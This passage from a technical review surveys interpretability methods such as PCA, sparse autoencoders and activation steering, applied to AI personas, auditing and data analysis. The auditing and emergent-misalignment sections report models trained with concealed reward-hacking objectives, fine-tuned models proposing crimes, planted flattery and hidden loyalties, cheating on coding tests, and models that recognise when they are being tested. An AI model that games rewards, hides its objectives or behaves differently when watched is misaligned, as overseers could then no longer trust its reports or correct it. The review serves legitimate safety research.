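A researcher who has a label for a component can often compute the same contrast directly. In the middle layer of each model, the first component and the Assistant Axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71. This is strong agreement in a space with thousands of dimensions, but at a cosine of 0.71 the two directions are about 45 degrees apart, and each accounts for only about half of the other's squared length.

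The first principal component and the Assistant Axis had similar effects in the steering tests, and both detected drift in the simulated conversations. But capping along the first component reduced harmful answers less than capping along the Assistant Axis, in both Qwen and Llama. In Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly earlier model than the main one, the first component did not isolate the usual persona. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend computing the difference of means in any new model.

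The recommendation makes sense for monitoring or steering, where the researcher needs a direction that is sure to separate the usual persona from the rest. The principal component is more informative about how the model organises personas. A difference of means would separate the assistant from the other roles even if this distinction were minor, whereas PCA, which doesn't use role labels, found it to be the largest one in the data.

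A map also depends on the texts used to make it. Sofroniew and colleagues made further sets of emotion vectors from dialogues, one for the emotion of whoever was speaking and one for that of the other person. Similar emotions had similar vectors within each set, and the pattern of similarities was nearly the same in both. But the two sets' vectors for the same emotion were almost perpendicular. Two maps can therefore look alike while measuring different things, and a valence component from one might fail to detect valence in the other.

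A useful safeguard is to check which passages in a large, varied collection of text score highest on a direction. The emotion vectors from the stories passed this test. The team also trained a probe to recognise a speaker's underlying emotion, whether or not the speaker expressed it. The probe identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 per cent of held-out dialogues, depending on the type, but it failed the test because its highest-scoring passages in ordinary documents had little emotional content.

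### Would a different sample give the same components?

To test whether the first component is stable, a researcher can repeatedly draw a random sample of the items, with replacement, and run PCA on each sample. The component is stable if it points in nearly the same direction every time, ignoring its sign.

A rough calculation shows what to expect. If n vectors are independent draws from a bell-shaped distribution, and two neighbouring components have variances λ₁ and λ₂, chance alone typically tilts one towards the other by an angle, in radians, of about

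√(λ₁λ₂/n) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

For the emotion vectors, n is 171 and the first two components account for 26 and 15 per cent of the variance, which gives a tilt of about 8 degrees. If a third component accounted for 13 per cent, the tilt between it and the second would be about 31 degrees. Only the plane containing those two components would then be reliable, as with the rotation ambiguity in the constructed example. A similar ambiguity may explain why arousal appeared as a mixture of the second and third components in some layers of Claude.

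The real items are less independent than the formula assumes, so the sampling should keep near-synonyms together, and do the same for the two vectors from each role. It should also resample the answers behind each average, because a role vector based on ten answers is much noisier than one based on a thousand.

### A component that only measures length

A component can also reflect the length of the activation vectors instead of a property of the items. Suppose each activation is (r, s), where r has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and s is 1 when a property is present and −1 when it is absent. If the property is present half of the time and unrelated to r, then r has variance 100 and s has variance 1. The first component lies along r, explains 99 per cent of the variance and measures almost exactly the length of the vector. After every activation is divided by its length, the first coordinate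 is almost constant and the second is about 0.01 or −0.01, so the first component measures the property.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, found an extreme case of this. Lee recorded Gemma 3 4B's activations as it prepared to classify statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (raising a real question without contradicting themselves). In layer 12, the first principal component explained 92.2 per cent of the variance and had a correlation of 0.99995 with the length of the activation vectors. When Lee scaled all the vectors to the same length, the first component's share fell to 26.1 per cent. An analyst who saw only the original figure might have concluded that one concept dominated the model's response to paradoxes.

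This small, single-author study used 85 prompts built from 17 philosophical examples, but its check is easy to repeat on any set of vectors and would be worth running on the role vectors. Their first component probably doesn't measure only length, because steering in its two directions has opposite effects, but length could still account for part of its variance.

Lee's results also show that PCA can miss information that is present. Plots of the first two components did not clearly separate the four kinds of statement in any layer examined. A linear probe could still tell coherent statements from the rest, with an average accuracy across the two classes of 0.69 in layer 12 and 0.79 in layer 18, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

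Lee also looked for the SAE features that were most active on each kind of statement. One was active on about three of the paradoxes (9 per cent) and on none of the other statements. Lee chose from more than 16,000 features and had no new prompts to test them on, so this could easily be due to chance or a shared phrase. Several features that were active on nearly every prompt also correlated with the length of the activations, as strongly as 0.91, so SAE features need the same check as principal components.

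## Finding the cause of unwanted behaviour

A researcher mapping roles or emotions starts with a list of them. Someone investigating why a model misbehaves has no such list, because the cause could be almost anything the model learned in training. SAE features suit this situation in principle, because they exist before the investigation begins and cover a wide range of topics. But the investigator can also question the model, search its training data, or compare its activations with those of an earlier version.

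### The auditing game

Anthropic researchers set up a test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scored its answers) and trained it to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that some teams used SAEs to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data.

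An SAE can help trace unwanted behaviour to training data because the same features apply to any text. An investigator can note which features are active on a suspicious answer, then read the training documents on which those features are most active. If those documents describe the suspicious behaviour, the model may have learned it from them.

Semantic search is a similar method that doesn't use the model's activations. It converts every document and the investigator's query into vectors, and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. It can find a passage on the right subject even if the wording differs from the query's. The auditing-game researchers tried it as a baseline, and Marks, who worked on the game, says it did well.

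Marks concludes from baselines like this one that the SAE's success is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first seemed, and that problems requiring interpretability are rarer than researchers had thought. He considers the auditing game almost entirely an example of the second, because it showed that training data are easier to understand by ordinary means than he had realised. Semantic search needs access to the training data, though, which an outside investigator often won't have.

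The game also can't show how much the SAE contributed, because a team with several tools might have succeeded without it. The same people can't play again once they know the answer.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o became malicious on unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on insecure code. They called this effect emergent misalignment, but its cause was unknown. In OpenAI's study of the cause, Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 examples for each subject. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

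None of this follows from the subject of the training data. To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model as it read pre-training text. They expected the concepts behind the new behaviour to come from pre-training, so they kept this SAE fixed and applied it to the later chat models. For each feature i, they computed

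Δᵢ = mean of zᵢ after fine-tuning − mean of zᵢ before fine-tuning

where zᵢ is the feature's value, averaged over the tokens of 44 prompts likely to reveal misalignment. They then narrowed down the features:

1. Average Δᵢ over nine misaligned models, rank the features by the result, and keep the top 1,000.
2. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these features, using a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, and keep the 40 that make it most misaligned.
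3. Repeat the steering at different strengths, and for each feature use the highest one that leaves no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.
4. Keep the ten features that control misalignment most strongly, and read the texts on which each is most active.

The feature with the strongest effect had the tenth-largest increase. In pre-training text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that told the model to adopt an unscrupulous persona. Its peak value distinguished these persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions (AUC 0.96) and from other jailbreaks (AUC 0.93). The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment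 in the fine-tuned models.

Most of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or fiction, and they had different effects. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. Models trained on obviously bad advice had higher values on a feature for sarcasm in fiction than models trained on subtly bad advice, and gave more absurd answers. Wang and colleagues consider this last pattern only suggestive.

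The researchers propose that pre-training teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen a malicious character that would plausibly give such advice, along with that character's other habits. They tested part of this explanation by steering the original model with the toxic persona feature and measuring its prediction loss on the fine-tuning data. The loss fell on every set of bad advice and rose on almost every set of good advice, so training on bad advice directly favours activating the feature.

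The feature also helped separate two problems that looked alike. Fine-tuning on some human-written data sets, including harmless ones, produced some misaligned answers too, but these models were also incoherent, and the toxic persona feature was not very active in them. The researchers concluded that this was probably a different effect. Lightly rewriting the data in GPT-4o's words reduced both the incoherence and the misalignment, which fits that conclusion.

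Researchers could also have formed the persona hypothesis without an SAE, by reading a model's written reasoning. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or names such as "AntiGPT". GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, so the SAE features provided more new information in its case.

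### Searching without a test for the behaviour

The ranking used prompts already known to reveal the problem, which an investigator may not have. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking with 100 random examples from each fine-tuning data set instead.

| Feature | Rank on the test prompts | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
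| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

The four features most clearly linked to misaligned characters all stayed in the top 100. A person could read 100 descriptions in an afternoon, and "toxic persona" would stand out. The steering step would still require a way to recognise misalignment in the answers, and the researchers don't know how it would work without one.

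They also looked for early signs of misalignment by mixing good and bad training data. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad. The misalignment score was still zero at that point, and rose only once bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests than in a comparison model, although both scored zero on the main test. Other tests showed that the cheating model was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

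These results suggest that a known feature can give a warning before a behavioural test does. They don't show that an SAE would have flagged the first misaligned model, because the researchers used nine misaligned models to select the feature. That selection also makes it less surprising that the feature perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the case was fairly easy. The behaviour was obvious, they had prompts that produced it, and a brief fine-tuning run on narrow data had changed little else. A developer comparing a model before and after months of varied training would see many more features change. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reduces one source of irrelevant changes by comparing the misaligned model with a model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field. If both models were trained on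 medical text, the increases in medical features largely cancel out.

### The same behaviour as one direction

Soligo and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in 2025 without an SAE. As Wang and colleagues describe it, they computed a difference-of-means direction between a misaligned model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them better behaved. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that separately trained models had nearly the same direction. The paper also extracts a persona subspace before any misaligned model exists and intervenes on it, which supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens something already present.

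Such a direction takes little data to compute. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses only 50 pairs of answers, though it warns that the result may also reflect the answers' content or style.

An SAE comparison is closely related to a difference of means. Each activation equals its SAE reconstruction plus an error e, so the change in the mean activation between two models is

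Δx̄ = Σᵢ Δᵢ fᵢ + Δē

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i and Δē is the change in the mean error. The SAE splits one arrow into a sum of labelled arrows plus a remainder. An investigator who only wants to suppress the behaviour can use the whole arrow. One who wants to know whether villainy, sarcasm or understatement is involved can look at the parts, as long as the remainder is small and the labels are right.

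Researchers can label a single direction too, by looking for the texts that score highest on it, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with their emotion vectors. But if the direction mixes several concepts, those texts may be hard to interpret. Soligo and colleagues dealt with this by computing a separate direction for each kind of misaligned behaviour, which requires the investigator to name the kinds first.

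PCA is less suited to this comparison than to mapping a set of personas. Suppose we pool equal numbers of activations from before and after fine-tuning, and the mean has shifted by Δ. As with the character counts, the covariance matrix splits into variation within the groups and variation between them:

C = C_within + ¼ ΔΔᵀ

A shift of length 2 adds a variance of only 1. If the prompts' topics have a variance of 5 along another direction, the first component will probably reflect the topics instead. Subtracting the two models' activations on identical text removes most of the topic variation, but standard PCA then centres the data by subtracting the average difference, which is the shift the investigator is looking for. The remaining components describe only how the change varies between texts. The investigator could skip the centring, but if the shift were consistent, the first component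 would then be close to the difference of means.

### Dictionaries trained on two models

A fixed SAE can miss a concept that appears only after fine-tuning, because its features come from the original model. Crosscoders, which the line-breaking study used to share features across layers, can also learn one dictionary for both the original and fine-tuned models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes each feature as having one direction in the original model and another in the fine-tuned model. A feature whose direction has length zero in the original model seems to be new.

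That inference often fails. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that artefacts of the L1 sparsity penalty affected most of the apparently chat-only features. The penalty can shrink a feature's direction in the base model to zero even when the base model represents the concept. BatchTopK, which has no such penalty, may avoid the problem. Another design, which *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) calls Diff-SAE, subtracts one model's activations from the other's on the same text and trains the dictionary on the differences, so it doesn't use features to represent what the models share.

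Comparing models' text can also reveal a lot. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts in two ways. In the first, a language model listed the differences and grouped them. In the second, a separate model with an SAE processed the answers, and the researchers looked for features that were active more often on one model's text. This use of an SAE gives no information about the tested models' own activations.

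One test model was a small Qwen model with emergent misalignment from training on risky financial advice. Both methods revealed that it gave harmful advice. The language-model method described this directly, while one SAE-based description referred to connecting words in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. Only the language-model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Neither method revealed that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman, because that assumption rarely showed in its answers. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

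### Tests on planted behaviours

AuditBench replaces the human teams with a language model, so researchers can repeat an investigation many times with different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret political loyalties or opposition to AI regulation. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. The combinations produced 56 models.

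The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools had another language model generate many varied prompts:

- 58.0 per cent when the model continued raw text outside the chat format
- 53.2 per cent when it wrote the user's next message
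- 51.6 per cent when it continued an answer whose opening words were already fixed

The SAE tool helped little with any type of model. It ran the model on 50 generic prompts, listed the 50 most active features at each token, and discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. Its clearest success was with models that had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation and had received the weaker of the two kinds of training against confessing. Using chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government, the investigator asked more about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with either of two prompting tools.

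Sometimes the investigator had a useful feature but didn't know how to use it. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results, the SAE tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator then asked general questions about coding and puzzles and never checked for cheating. A more capable investigator might have done better, so the low scores partly reflect Haiku's limitations.

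The design of the tool matters too. Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much they had changed from the original model, whereas the AuditBench tool listed the features active on generic prompts. Comparing with the original model was also possible for AuditBench, since all its models started from the same public Llama model, and it might have helped. Sheshadri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The same work suggests that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of the activations.

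Later results show that the success of honesty steering depends heavily on how it is done. In AuditBench, steering with an honesty direction lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) computed the direction from new contrasting examples and applied it differently. On models taught through documents, its investigator succeeded in about 83 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with 42 to 44 per cent without steering. The best prompting tool did about as well on the same kinds of model. This result supports using a supervised direction for honesty, a general property that an investigator can name without knowing what the model is hiding.

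A low score for one SAE tool therefore doesn't rule out better ones. It's also unclear whether any of these rankings would hold for faults that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes this point about tests with planted behaviours in general, and adds that results can vary considerably with how the researchers trained the model.

### Explaining activations in words

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with a paragraph of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The loss is the squared error

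‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V the model that writes the description and R the model that reads it. Both start as copies of the model under study and first learn from summaries of text, which keeps the descriptions readable. The finished versions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions indicated that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, where someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. As in the auditing game, the researchers traced the behaviour to the training data, but this time they did not use an SAE.

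Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied the model from the auditing game. Automated investigators with these descriptions found the root cause of its misalignment more often than investigators with the baseline tools, and could succeed even without seeing its training data, when semantic search could not have helped them.

The descriptions often contain false details, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions. Reconstruction doesn't penalise such errors much if the general subject is right. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a true description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent versions of itself with one to four false claims only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

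The describing model may also merely repeat nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions stated the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions, even though it didn't appear in the prompts, so some of the information must have come from the activations. Longer training doesn't reliably fix the method's weaknesses. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing found that it could worsen performance on some auditing tests.

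The label on an SAE feature can be wrong, but it is the same every time, so an investigator can check it once against many texts and then rely on it. However, the SAE may have no feature for a particular thought. A written description can express that thought, but the investigator has to check each description separately.

### Features in system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. The cards for recent Claude models describe SAE features as one of several investigative tools. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) has sections on how the model's internal representations changed during training and on the effects of inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness, which is the recognition that a situation is a test. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists SAE features, activation oracles and attribution graphs among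 the methods it tried.

SAE features had a larger role in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of a third-party summary of the card, lists features including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features affected the model's output. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a feature's value changed slightly. *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from training and monitored them with features for reward hacking, deception, distress and evaluation awareness. Nobody could read that many transcripts, and a feature can be active even when the text looks innocent.

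The best-known figure on evaluation awareness comes from other methods. *Evaluation Awareness*, also from the summary, reports that analysis of the model's internals indicated that it privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. *White-Box Interpretability* attributes this work to written explanations of activations and to directions computed from contrasting examples.

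*Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's statement that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Nobody can check such a claim directly against what the model represents, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measurements changed as expected. Their descriptions mentioned tests more often on evaluation transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. In the later card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that internal analyses showed Mythos 5 recognising some of its reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

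In these cards, Anthropic is describing its own models, and it rarely compares SAE features with simpler methods on the same question. The cards therefore show that Anthropic finds the features worth using, but they are weak evidence that it needed them.

### Where SAE features made a difference

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case in which SAE features led investigators to a cause that other methods would not have pointed to directly. Seeing which features had changed gave them a reason to look for texts about fictional villains in the pre-training data, and those texts explained the behaviour. Searching the much smaller fine-tuning data would have turned up bad car advice and insecure code, but nothing about villains. Questioning the model would have shown that it was malicious, and a difference of means would have given them a way to suppress this, but neither would have directed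 them to the pre-training texts without further work.

Wang and colleagues say the SAE let them make progress faster than simpler methods based on activations. This is their judgement, as they didn't run a controlled comparison, but it fits the fact that the SAE gave them a short list of labelled candidates to test by steering. The advantage lasts only until someone has a good hypothesis, because simpler supervised methods can then replace the SAE.

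The auditing game and AuditBench provide much weaker evidence that SAEs contribute something other methods do not, because semantic search or varied prompting could find traces of the behaviours. Both methods need fewer resources than training an SAE, so an investigator would sensibly try them first and turn to SAE features if the training data are unavailable or too large to search without a lead, or if the model's answers look normal.

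## Finding unknown patterns in data

In the auditing game, investigators used SAE features to search a model's training data. Researchers can also use SAE features to search other collections, such as news headlines or political speeches, even if they have no interest in the network that supplies the activations. They are using the network only to read the data, so it matters little whether a feature affects what the network does. A feature is useful if it helps them find a pattern they can confirm by other means.

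### From headlines to hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced HypotheSAEs, a method for finding out what in a text predicts an outcome. One of their datasets comes from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed its visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. The method works as follows:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a vector of 1,536 numbers that represents the whole text, using a model from OpenAI.
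2. Train a TopK SAE on these embeddings. The headlines needed only two small SAEs, with 256 and 32 features.
3. Select the features that best predict the outcome.
4. Show GPT-4o ten texts on which a selected feature has high values and ten on which it is only weakly active, and ask for a concept that distinguishes them. Do this three times and keep the description that best predicts the feature's activity on other texts.
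5. Have GPT-4o-mini mark which held-out texts fit each description, and test whether these marks predict the outcome.

Step 3 uses the lasso, a regression with a penalty on the size of its weights:

(1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

Here y contains the N outcomes, Z contains the feature values for each text, and β contains one weight per feature. Raising λ sets more weights to exactly zero, and the researchers adjusted it until 20 features remained. For the headlines, they used a version for yes-or-no outcomes and took the difference between the feature values of the two competing headlines.

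Step 5 doesn't use the SAE at all. A wrong description should therefore fail the test, even if the feature behind it predicts the outcome well. Movva and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a description can lose. Let S be the difference between the average outcome when a condition holds and when it doesn't. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(feature inactive), P(description does not apply))

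Precision and recall measure how well the description matches the feature's activity. Suppose the feature is active on 10 per cent of texts, the description applies to 10 per cent, and precision and recall are both 0.9. Then δ is 0.11, and if the feature has a difference of 0.25, its description must have a difference of at least 0.14. If precision and recall are both 0.79, that minimum falls to about 0.02. The bound is of little use for headlines, where the largest difference for any description was 0.26, so the held-out test matters more.

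### Scores and baselines

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods, and generated 20 hypotheses with each:

- BERTopic sorts the embeddings into clusters, one per topic. The researchers then selected and described topics much as they did SAE features.
- NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome, has a language model describe its neurons, and keeps descriptions that improve the predictions.
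- HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples, asks for hypotheses, and requests new ones based on the examples that the old ones get wrong.

The table shows how many of the 20 hypotheses were significant on held-out data when tested together, after correcting for multiple comparisons. It also shows how well all 20 jointly predicted the outcome, measured by AUC for headlines and speeches and by R² for restaurant ratings.

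| Method | Headlines, significant | Headlines, AUC | Restaurant reviews, significant | Restaurant reviews, R² | Speeches, significant | Speeches, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 0.69 | 15 | 0.76 | 15 | 0.70 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 0.62 | 12 | 0.65 | 10 | 0.64 |
| NLParam | 5 | 0.66 | 11 | 0.58 | 8 | 0.65 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 0.65 | 12 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.68 |

Headlines that mentioned surprise or embarrassment tended to get more clicks, while those that asked the reader a question or described helping a community tended to get fewer. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but some of the hypotheses it used, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", almost restate the rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

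The method also did well on data with known answers. The researchers marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of the five most common categories, then checked whether each method could recover those categories. HypotheSAEs' descriptions matched the true categories with an average F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for each of the other two methods. Most of its errors were in scope. For example, it described a category that covered roads across the northeastern United States as "a New York State Route".

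These baselines are weaker than they look. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the larger GPT-4o. To limit costs, the researchers also gave NLParam and HypoGeniC at most 20,000 training texts, although HypotheSAEs used 200,000 restaurant reviews and 114,000 speech excerpts. The SAE has a real advantage here, because scoring every text with a language model is expensive. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs cost $1.29, HypoGeniC $11.02 and NLParam $69.92 at January 2025 prices. But these language models all date from 2024, and a newer one that could read thousands of texts at once might propose better hypotheses.

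BERTopic is the most informative comparison because it starts from the same embeddings and differs mainly in using clusters instead of SAE features. It had only one significant result on headlines, probably because two headlines for the same article usually belong to the same topic, so the topic can't explain why one got more clicks. The gap was smaller on reviews and speeches, where SAE features produced 15 significant hypotheses each and BERTopic produced 12 and 10. This is reasonable evidence that describing a text by several features works better than assigning it to one cluster.

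The main comparison doesn't test PCA in place of the SAE, though this would have been easy with the other steps unchanged. PCA would probably make step 4 harder, because almost every text has a non-zero coordinate on every component and a description would have to cover both ends of the component. Peng and colleagues report that selecting coordinates of the embeddings without an SAE gave worse hypotheses. This doesn't settle whether PCA would also do worse, because its components are not the original coordinates.

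### Whether the hypotheses are new or useful

Researchers had already studied both the headlines and the speeches closely. An earlier analysis of the speeches, from the 2005 to 2007 US Congress, listed 300 two- and three-word phrases typical of one party. Counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret. For example, Democrats used the phrase "oil companies" more often, but the phrase alone doesn't show whether they were praising or attacking the companies. The matching hypothesis was about criticism of oil companies.

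A hypothesis can pass the test and still be uninteresting. The strongest sign of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which members use to move business along. Republicans had the majority in both chambers, so this probably shows who was running the proceedings and reveals little about what the parties believed. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses such cases by changing step 3. The researcher lists variables that are already understood, and the method selects features that predict the outcome after accounting for those variables.

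Another risk is that researchers generate and test hypotheses on the same data. Movva and colleagues avoid this by testing hypotheses on held-out texts. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which applies the approach in economics, uses an SAE trained on an outside corpus. The list of candidate concepts is therefore fixed before the researcher sees the data, and formal statistical tests can account for the number of concepts on it.

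The results depend heavily on the quality of the descriptions. In a further experiment, Movva and colleagues generated ten descriptions for each of 20 features of the restaurant reviews. The descriptions that best matched their features jointly explained 76 per cent of the variance in ratings, and the worst-matching ones explained 61 per cent. For one feature, the best description was about disputes over bills and refunds. The worst was about managers responding to a complaint, and had almost no relation to the rating.

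The researchers also measured where predictive information was lost. On restaurant reviews, the largest loss came from turning features into words. On speeches, it came from keeping only 20 of the 4,096 features. On headlines, the AUC fell by 0.08 between the embeddings and the full set of SAE features, before any features were selected. Some information that predicted clicks was therefore missing from the SAE features, or at least harder to use there, and no later step could have recovered it.

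### Reading data with an existing SAE

HypotheSAEs trains a new SAE for each dataset and requires an outcome to predict. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead use one existing SAE for any text. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B and pass the activations from one layer to an SAE with 65,536 features, which Goodfire trained on chat data. They then take each feature's highest value in the document. This gives them a long list of labelled properties for each document, which they use for four tasks.

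The simplest method is to compare two datasets by subtracting how often each feature appears in one from how often it appears in the other. The researchers tested this on film descriptions of known genres and on answers that a model had written in different tones. A language model rated how closely the top five features matched the true difference, on a scale where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related. The average rating was 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone.

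They also used the SAE to find differences between the answers of different chat models, and compared it with two methods in which a language model read pairs of answers, proposed differences, and then summarised or clustered them. When a language model checked every answer, the differences found by the SAE method were larger on average. The language-model methods cost two to eight times as much, partly because they had to reread the answers for each new comparison.

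The scoring probably favoured the SAE, however, because the SAE method ranks features by the size of the difference. The method also used a language model to relabel and summarise the top 200 features, so it was not a pure alternative to language models. In the comparison described in the previous section, Kempf and colleagues found a language-model method competitive with an SAE on much the same task. The SAE's lead therefore seems to depend on how researchers build and score the baseline.

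SAE features have a clearer advantage when a researcher wants to group texts by something other than their subject. Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems using only the 500 features whose labels were most similar to "step by step reasoning". The clusters differed in how the solutions were written, for example with "First" and "Then" or with "so" and "since". Ordinary embeddings grouped the same solutions by whether the problem was about time, money or counting objects. Embeddings designed to follow instructions also grouped them by subject, even when told to group by reasoning style.

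The SAE method has the same advantage in search. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while the SAE method returned one that kept repeating the same French words. Across six collections, the SAE method generally matched or beat the alternatives on queries of this kind. It did best on text similar to the chat data used to train the SAE. Combining it with the best alternative worked better than using either alone.

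### Spurious patterns in training data

A dataset can contain accidental links between properties, and a model trained on it may learn them. To look for such links, Jiang and colleagues measured how often each pair of features occurred in the same document:

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of documents that contain feature i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both features. The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they only ever appear together. If each feature appears in 1 per cent of documents and both appear in 0.8 per cent, the score is 0.91. Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers kept only pairs whose labels had different meanings.

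Researchers tested the SAE method by hiding ten generated texts among 990 ordinary documents. The generated texts had unusual combinations of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis or baseball rules in slang. The SAE method found the combinations. A language model that read all 1,000 texts and listed up to ten correlations found them only sometimes, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the documents.

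In real data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model, the method found that features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the answers. This happened because many solutions ended with the sentence "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote them.

The researchers then wrote new prompts to see what Tulu 3 had learned. It often used the sentence when a problem had several parts and involved a character, even if the problem was about programming. The language-model baseline had missed this pattern. But the sentence has fixed wording, so a program that searched for unusually common phrases in answers to mathematical prompts would probably have found it too.

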